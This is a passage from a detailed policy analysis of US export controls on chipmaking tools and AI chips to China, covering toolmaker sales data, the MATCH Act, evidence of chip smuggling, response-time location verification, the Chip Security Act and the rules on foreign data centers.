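Allen found that the three biggest US toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. This is good evidence that controls did not quickly destroy their Chinese business. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because Allen thinks Chinese factories were buying early to avoid future controls. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021. This suggests that controls did not start the boom, but it does not show how fast spending would have grown without them.

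Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, according to the House Select Committee, though Allen puts the 2023 figure at 9.6 percent. They grew mainly outside lithography, and McGuire estimates that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometer chips. So Reinsch may be right that American firms are losing sales of ordinary tools, while the most important chokepoint, lithography, remains.

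McGuire also says the best foreign chipmakers' lead over China has widened from two generations in 2019 to three. But Khan put the gap at three generations in 2021, before the main controls, so whether the lead has grown depends on the starting point.

Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate starts with the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. China's 70 percent share would be about 90 machines. A machine that can expose 275 wafers an hour could make 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped, or about 216 million for all 90. A 7-nanometer chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of them take two to four exposures each on these machines. At roughly 100 exposures per wafer, the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year, whereas Fedasiuk and Torres's own figure is "several million."

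No factory would reach this theoretical capacity, since machines need repairs, other tools are scarce and many chips are defective. But even a tenth of it could be enough to meet Huawei's reported 2026 target of 1.6 million processor dies, because each wafer holds dozens of them. If so, China already has the lithography machines it needs for that target, and banning new sales would do less in the near term than banning servicing.

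### What toolmakers sold to China

The House Select Committee had better sales data than any of the institutes, because it got figures directly from the five largest toolmakers. The toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024, which was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than they sold there in 2022.

The committee then looked at sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list when they bought the equipment. Between 2022 and 2024, these sales fell by 56 percent for the three American firms, to $786 million. They more than tripled for ASML and Tokyo Electron, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. This supports Reinsch's argument that firms in other countries gain when the US acts alone. Tokyo Electron's figure is more relevant because ASML mostly sells lithography machines that no American company makes.

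McGuire misreported one of these results. He told the subcommittee that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies had tripled while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. In the committee's report, the 50 percent figure is the growth in the restricted companies' share of that revenue, which means the total at least doubled. More of the increase therefore came from a general rise in Chinese purchases than McGuire suggested.

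American firms also sold a lot to companies the US later restricted. These buyers provided about a tenth of Lam Research's revenue from China in 2023 and about half in 2024, while sales to companies already restricted fell sharply. The committee suspects that the new customers were taking over the work of the restricted ones, though it does not accuse Lam of breaking any law. It concluded that controls on equipment should apply to all of China, because Chinese companies can set up or find a substitute company faster than BIS can list it.

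Suppliers could still get licenses to sell to companies on the Entity List. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, with the rest pending or returned. The approvals were probably for older equipment, and they followed the lenient policy BIS set when it listed SMIC in 2020.

Early figures for 2025 suggest that sales to restricted companies fell after the December 2024 rule. McGuire takes this as a sign that the expanded foreign direct product rule worked. But ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to these companies seem to have fallen too, even though BIS had exempted exports from their home countries. The committee thought the two firms might have delayed some sales until later in the year.

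### The MATCH Act

The committee made nine recommendations. It wanted the US to restrict nearly all equipment that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the size that advanced factories use, and to press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. If they refused, the committee wanted BIS to apply the foreign direct product rule to their exports. It also called for location tracking on machines that China could still buy, rewards for whistleblowers, and a ban on Chinese tools in any factory that uses American or allied ones.

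In April 2026, 15 members of Congress from both parties introduced a narrower measure, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month. According to Huxiu, the bill would ban exports to China of immersion lithography machines and several other tools, including some that make the vertical connections inside HBM. It would also ban servicing, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training. Facilities linked to named companies such as SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and the toolmaker Naura could lose access to other equipment. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington could restrict their companies directly.

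Supporters tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to include it with two other chip control measures. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8, and it included the MATCH Act, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Final votes were due around mid-December.

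The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since at least June. In November, its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media article that cites Reuters.

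ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. Huxiu cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on immersion sales and servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October that the act would speed up Chinese development of rival machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), also in Chinese state media. But ASML executives have told investors that losing Chinese growth would matter little in the long run. Former chief executive Peter Wennink said, "The fabs would be built somewhere else." Khan made the same assumption when estimating that exporters would lose only about two years of sales.

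### Where the bill's ideas came from

Research institutes had proposed the bill's central measure six years earlier. In 2020, Khan and Flynn called for a ban on immersion lithography exports, and NSCAI wanted much the same. Khan also wanted to stop foreign firms from repairing China's machines. McGuire is a personal link between NSCAI and Congress, since he testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee five months before the full committee approved the bill.

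But the Select Committee had published most of the same proposals a month earlier, and McGuire endorsed all of them, so his testimony was probably not the main source. The bill also differs from his advice. McGuire wanted BIS to suspend the allies' exemptions immediately and restore them to each country that matched US rules, as the US had done when it built the coalition against Russia in 2022. The MATCH Act gives allies time to negotiate first, which is closer to the committee's approach. Its ban on named types of tools is also narrower than the 300-millimeter cutoff both McGuire and the committee supported.

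Fedasiuk and Torres proposed additions to the MATCH Act, so their proposals cannot have inspired it. They want BIS to define restricted lithography machines by measurable features, such as how accurately a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next. These definitions would work like the performance limits for AI chips and would make it harder for buyers to present an advanced machine as one for older chips.

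The institutes supplied the idea of controlling immersion machines well before Congress took it up, but the bill's demand that allies match US rules could just as easily have come from American toolmakers. They lose business when allied competitors such as Tokyo Electron can sell what they cannot, and the Select Committee says it incorporated toolmakers' feedback where appropriate.

### The Cold War precedent

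CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from 1949 to 1994 without a treaty. The US, most of its NATO allies and Japan met regularly in Paris to agree on which technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Allied controls can evidently last for decades, but *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study co-written by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, finds that CoCom's members struggled to keep them effective.

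CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a short list of militarily important goods. In the 1970s they approved thousands of exceptions a year, and the Soviet Union became very good at acquiring goods that were still restricted. The Pentagon calculated from leaked Soviet documents that these acquisitions had reduced the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Still, a Defense Department official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. CSET and NSCAI hoped for a gain of about that size, so CoCom's record is less discouraging than its failures suggest.

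The most notorious failure involved Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg, which sold the Soviets milling machines that helped make submarine propellers quieter. Toshiba at first refused, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. A comparable violation would be harder to hide today because only a few firms make the most advanced chipmaking tools. Lithography machines also need regular maintenance, which gives the supplier's government some control after the sale.

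In other ways, China is a harder target. The Soviet Union often made poor use of the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese companies learn from foreign technology and improve on it. US allies also trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet bloc, and they feel less threatened by China. Mastanduno therefore expects allies to cooperate only while the controls stay selective and Washington does not impose its own rules on them.

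McGuire and the Select Committee recommend nearly the reverse, because narrow controls have been easy to get around. A ban on all 300-millimeter equipment would be simpler to enforce than a list of companies, but it would also stop sales to factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which allied governments have the least reason to give up.

Exceptions caused resentment in CoCom too. When Washington asked for more of them, other members did the same. The Dutch government now objects that the US wants allies to stop supplying older machines to China while the US itself sells China advanced AI chips.

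## Tracing smuggled chips and verifying where chips are

ASML's technicians service its immersion machines regularly, so the company usually knows where they are. Nvidia has no such contact with most of its AI chips, many of which pass through server makers, distributors and resellers before they reach a data center. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the US controls assume someone can check who has a chip after its sale and notice if it moves through a third country, but provide no way to do either.

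Some researchers search public records for signs of diverted chips. Others have designed ways to check where a chip is, and Congress may soon require chip sellers to use one.

### What public records can show

Chinese military units, universities and state bodies publish notices when they want to buy equipment, and these often name the chip. Researchers search the notices for restricted chips and look up the sellers in company registries. They also search customs data for shipments that went to China through another country.

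| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender or request for proposals | A buyer wanted a particular chip | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Awarded contract | A named seller agreed to supply the chip | Whether the chip arrived, and how and when it entered China |
| Customs record | A company declared certain goods on a certain route | Whether the declaration was true, and who used the goods |
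| Company registry | Who owns and runs a company on paper | Who really controls it, and whether it broke any law |
| Indictment | What prosecutors say happened, with some of their evidence | Whether a court will agree, and how common such cases are |

An H100 in China is better evidence of diversion than an A100, A800 or H800. Nvidia could sell the A100 to China without a license until August 2022, and the A800 and H800 until late 2023, so a later order for one of these may be for old stock. The US required a license for the H100 before Nvidia had sold it in China in volume.

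### Military and university purchases

The largest of the recent studies comes from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s kept appearing in the records after each round of controls. Costello traced a network of 374 companies, including state-owned firms, shell companies and commercial intermediaries. Some sellers had put American chips inside servers that the paperwork described as domestic.

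Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military from getting advanced American chips. The records are good evidence of persistent demand and a large resale market, but weaker evidence of how many chips arrived after the controls took effect, especially for the three older models.

In *Silicon Twist*, CSET found American chips in the Chinese military's 2020 purchases, which predated the controls. In April 2026, CSET published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, in which McFaul and Bresnick review thousands of AI-related documents from 2023 to 2026 and report hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. In July 2024, another unit sought supercomputer time and required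 a supplier that could provide V100 or A100 chips.

McFaul and Bresnick accept that they can't tell from these requests how much American hardware the Chinese military uses. Many of the same documents call for domestic technology. But at least some units asked for Nvidia's chips by name, which counts against a claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the Chinese military doesn't need the chips and couldn't rely on them.

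In *Covert Compute*, published in September, C4ADS (2026) used government records from July 2025 to January 2026 to show that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips often came as part of much larger orders, from sellers with no credentials as Nvidia dealers. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also examined who owned Megaspeed, a large Singapore-based importer.

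C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives four examples of the purchases and marks which contracts the buyers had awarded. A state telecoms research institute had awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. The other two entries are awarded contracts, one for networking and storage equipment with a Huawei server and one for a facial recognition server, but neither names an AI chip. The fact sheet takes some of its ownership data from WireScreen, so the two organizations' findings are not completely independent.

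### How many chips?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The best-known estimate is from CNAS, which in June 2025 put the number smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is dozens of times the bottom, so the median is a rough guess.

The public records account for very little of the smuggling that CNAS estimates. The universities in the C4ADS study paid about $30,000 a chip on average. At that price, the $13.4 million of diverted shipments would have bought around 440 chips over three years, or 0.3 percent of CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone. CNAS's estimate could still be right, because C4ADS looked at only a few routes and counted only chips named in the documents. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the total. But the CNAS figure rests mostly on inferences about shipments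 that no published record shows.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is more cautious. It calls the diversion of AI chips to China indisputable but the exact volume unknown, which is probably as much as the public evidence supports.

### Nvidia's change of position

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted Nvidia's AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgment that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

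Huang still denied that Nvidia had broken export laws or knowingly diverted anything. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain in which the smuggler might be "our customers' customers' customer." He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, although it had stopped selling to Megaspeed after being kept from looking at some of the boxes. The Justice Department is also investigating.

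So the dispute has moved from whether smuggling happens to who should have noticed it. US law is fairly lenient toward Nvidia and the server makers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that they are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. The companies must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, but the US may need another government's help to see their records or arrest anyone.

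### Checking documents and visiting data centers

Avellar and Grunewald's paper is a guide to checks that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. It comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank where Grunewald works.

The least intrusive check is to trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. It works best for confirming that US companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Sellers could also investigate their customers' owners more thoroughly before a sale, but this wouldn't show what happens to the chips later.

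An inspector can visit a data center and compare the chips' serial numbers with export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. BIS also lacks a record of how many chips a company should have now, because export filings show only how many it has received over time.

Inspectors can be fooled as well. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators put non-working replicas in place of servers they had already shipped, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want companies to submit their representatives' credentials in advance, so inspectors can check them on arrival. Inspectors should also test whether the machines run.

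Video inspections cost less, but staff could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. An auditor can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking someone to open a particular rack. Even honest inspections of the right building can miss a violation elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where it relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program.

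BIS could also ask owners to send in chips chosen at random. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which would check it and send it back. Data centers already remove chips routinely. At one US supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 A100s and H100s each year because of faults.

Random checks are more likely to catch large secret sales than small ones. Suppose a data center should have 1,000 chips and its owner has secretly sold 100 of them. If BIS asks to see 20 at random, it has about an 88 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If the owner has sold only 10, the chance is about 18 percent. BIS would also need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake.

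Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in and video inspections as highly effective, but CSET considers them less robust than location checks based on a chip's response time.

### How a response time limits distance

This kind of location check relies on a secret cryptographic key stored in each chip. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip uses its key to prove its identity in the reply. The server times the exchange. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

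Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = (signal speed × response time) ÷ 2.

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the 4 milliseconds cover the trip both ways, so the chip can be at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometers away. That rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

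Because a smuggler might have a faster connection than ordinary fiber, the regulator can calculate the distance limit using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. This raises the limit to 600 kilometers, and a reply from Hong Kong would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the fiber calculation puts it anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, which is far enough to include Hong Kong. But the chip could also be in Malaysia on a congested network. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate. So is no reply, since the chip may be in China, broken or switched off.

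Small delays also limit precision, since one extra millisecond of processing adds 100 kilometers to the distance calculated for fiber. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building or, in some cases, tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

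### What location checks would cost and miss

Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the software for the chips would cost less than $1 million to develop and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips at the price Chinese universities paid. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial." Engineers have built a basic version of the software for the H100, and Nvidia is reportedly developing a version that will appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

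The biggest gap is before installation, because a chip can't respond until it is plugged in and connected to a network. The system therefore wouldn't detect a diversion during shipping or storage. Huang told the Senate that data centers often left computers in their boxes for weeks or months. A regulator could set a deadline for each chip's first response, but the check would reveal nothing until then.

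Smugglers could also attack the system. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners can slow a reply to hide a chip's location, use unusually fast connections to mislead a system calibrated for ordinary connections, or try to take over a landmark server. They recommend placing more servers near places with a high risk of diversion and creating a registry that ties each chip to a location. CSET wrote that these limitations had "received insufficient attention" and reduced the approach's net value, though it still expected location checks to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs.

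CSET recommends combining response-time checks with physical inspections, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest running the response-time checks continuously and inspecting in person only when something looks wrong. Following up those leads takes people, but BIS is short of staff and has outdated technology. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say wouldn't completely close the gap. They want private auditors to do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

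It also matters who runs the servers, because a company that loses a customer whenever it reports a missing chip has less reason to look hard than an independent operator does. CSET wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a trusted third party to operate the system to avoid a conflict of interest. Nvidia is moving toward running its own system. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require cloud providers outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date.

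### From institute papers to a bill

The institutes had worked out most of this before Congress acted. In a 2023 paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed ways to check chips at random, and Avellar and Grunewald credit them with the idea of asking owners to return chips. The design with landmark servers comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne.

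Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. They said they were responding to reports of restricted chips reaching China, including some by Reuters (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill's original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

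A revised version two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce several choices. Sellers could use periodic audits at the data center, a US company's certification that it still controlled the chips, "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server," or another mechanism that Commerce approved. The ping-based option closely matches the IAPS design and is the best textual evidence that institute research reached the bill's drafters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because internet researchers had used "landmark" in the same sense for years, and Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democrat, is a physicist who could have found the method without a think tank.

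In August 2025, an amendment filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) extended the deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had endorsed it the day before. The committee took up a package of other chip bills on April 22. McFaul and Bresnick published their findings shortly before that session, too late to influence the vote on the Chip Security Act, and took no position on any particular bill.

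The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the working prototype and Nvidia's development plans make Foster's account believable.

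Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, instead of random ones. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long and suspects that industry pressure extended it. Rehman has no legal training and offers no evidence of the lobbying, but IAPS also recommends random inspections. The committee's text also lets Commerce choose audits and skip response-time checks, so the bill could pass without making the institutes' preferred method mandatory.

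The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would lead to about $12 million in federal spending through 2031. That figure leaves out what companies would spend.

Congressional leaders added the bill to the annual defense legislation along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the three measures gained momentum after the public learned of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The move to include them had begun by July, before the scandal, so the scandal can't be the only cause. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban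 Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed shortly before the hearing began. Huang's testimony there therefore didn't decide the matter.

Leaders released the text on December 8, when the House expected to vote within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which would let the Commerce Department choose the method. Foster is already planning a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid operating license before they could connect.

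## Controlling data centers abroad

A location check can confirm that an H100 is in the Malaysian data center its owner declared, but it can't show who is using it. A company in Beijing could be renting the chip over the internet, which involves no smuggling. US export rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

### Two ways around a chip ban

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that BIS considered it an export to ship hardware abroad or to let someone abroad download software. A customer who only used a program on someone else's server received neither a chip nor a copy of the code. A data center in Singapore could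 therefore buy a thousand H100s and rent them all to a Chinese company that could not have imported one without a license.

The Chinese company could also ask a foreign subsidiary to buy the chips. In October 2023, BIS extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad to prevent this, but a gap seems to have reopened in 2025.

CSET had identified the rental problem by January 2021, when a brief by Khan suggested vetting large cloud customers. Officials left this idea out of the October 2022 controls. A Chinese company gains less from renting chips than from owning them, because the operator can cut it off, which is a reason to try vetting before a ban. But WireScreen's study of military purchases found that research institutes linked to the Chinese military were increasingly renting chips from commercial data centers, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought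 Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration responded by limiting how many advanced chips most countries could have. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, it released BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule eased this requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

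| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The US and 18 close partners | Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | Few limits for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore | Up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer without a license, and larger purchases within a national ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | License, with a presumption of denial |

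Each buyer had an annual allowance equivalent to 1,700 H100s, and the national ceiling was equivalent to about 50,000. Exporters could split a buyer's allowance across any number of shipments, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

Companies could buy more if the government approved them in advance. BIS had started a program for trusted foreign data centers with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), and the Diffusion Rule split it into two types of approval. Companies from the US and its close partners could get a single "universal" approval to build in many countries. They could then put up to 25 percent of their AI computing power in countries outside the top group, but no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. Other companies needed a separate approval for each country.

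These limits would have restricted renting indirectly, since a Chinese company can't rent many chips in a country that has few. Kelley Drye adds that BIS split the program partly because one company may own a data center while others guard it or use its computing power.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without training it, so a limit on chips does little good if the weights leak. The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at 40 percent of full speed would need about 290 days to perform that many.

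Several people who had worked on the 2022 controls were still in government, including Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, both formerly of CSET. They may have brought the center's ideas into the Diffusion Rule, but the rule's details seem to come mostly from earlier government work. BIS had created the approval program, and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models developers had to report. Khan's 13 options in 2021 did not include a national ceiling or a control on model weights. Khan had also wanted governments to allow most commercial chip sales, even to China, while the Diffusion Rule put limits on sales to friendly countries.

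### Why officials dropped it

The Diffusion Rule made Washington responsible for deciding how much computing power many countries could buy. Industry and US partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule split the European Union, placing ten members in the top country group and 17, including Poland, in the middle one. A government in the middle group could reasonably ask why it faced a limit when BIS had found no diversion in its country.

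Exporters did not have to follow most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Trump officials said the restrictions were stifling US technology firms.

BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. In March 2026, the Commerce Department announced a plan for tiered licensing of advanced chips, then withdrew it just over a week later because the US AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Companies failed to stop the 2022 and 2023 chip controls but succeeded against two broader licensing plans, which suggests that industry has more influence over controls on sales to the rest of the world than over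 controls on sales to China.

### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy the chips?

Chris McGuire told The New York Times that dropping the Diffusion Rule had made it legal for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. This is probably because the rule had replaced older, narrower license requirements with a worldwide one, which BIS then declined to enforce. Morrison Foerster says that it was unclear which parts of the rule remained valid, and that BIS had to restore earlier country-based requirements in November 2026.

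On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that companies needed a license to sell controlled chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. BIS told exporters to "continue" seeking licenses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, and that wording suggests BIS believed the requirement had never lapsed. But BIS did not require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing the chips they had, at least "until further notice." The clarification therefore affected new purchases more than chips that subsidiaries already owned, and it did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

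WireScreen's researchers had briefed administration officials and congressional staff on their study the week before the clarification. The briefing is weak evidence that the study caused the clarification, because the study was mainly about military purchases inside China and a week is very little time to settle a disputed question of export law.

### Megaspeed

Singapore-based Megaspeed International became the best-known example of both renting out AI chips and suspected chip smuggling. It uses chips in Southeast Asian data centers, some of them in Malaysia, to provide computing power to Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US officials also suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal without a license. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026)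 cites reports that Alice Huang, who used to lead the company, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

The Commerce and Justice Departments say Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

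Singapore confirmed that it had investigated whether someone had falsely declared the destination of servers exported to Malaysia. Malaysia was also investigating, and its trade ministry said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The affair also exposed a dispute in the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a White House meeting for failing to designate Megaspeed a possible security threat, according to CNN reporting summarized in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

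### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the rental problem separately. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export controls to remote access. Lawler argued that controls on physical exports left China free to "access our tech through the cloud." The House has passed the bill.

The bill would settle whether the Commerce Department has the authority to regulate remote access. BIS had said since 2009 that its rules didn't cover cloud computing, and Tom's Hardware noted doubts about the department's authority when news of a planned remote access rule appeared in August 2026. BIS eventually avoided much of the problem by controlling the chips that go into a data center instead of the cloud service.

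### The rule of November 2026

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on November 16, which took effect three days later, has two main controls. One applies to data centers anywhere in the world that serve Chinese companies. The other applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries that BIS says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion."

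| | Data centers serving Chinese companies | Chips for the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| When a seller needs a license | It knows the chips are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to such companies | Any sale of advanced chips, unless an exclusion applies |
| US-based companies | Covered | Excluded, if the seller files reports |
| Main exemption | Systems that recommend products or posts | Chips going to US companies and their subsidiaries |

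The first control also applies to companies based in Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. It depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is based, so companies can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. Officials review license applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

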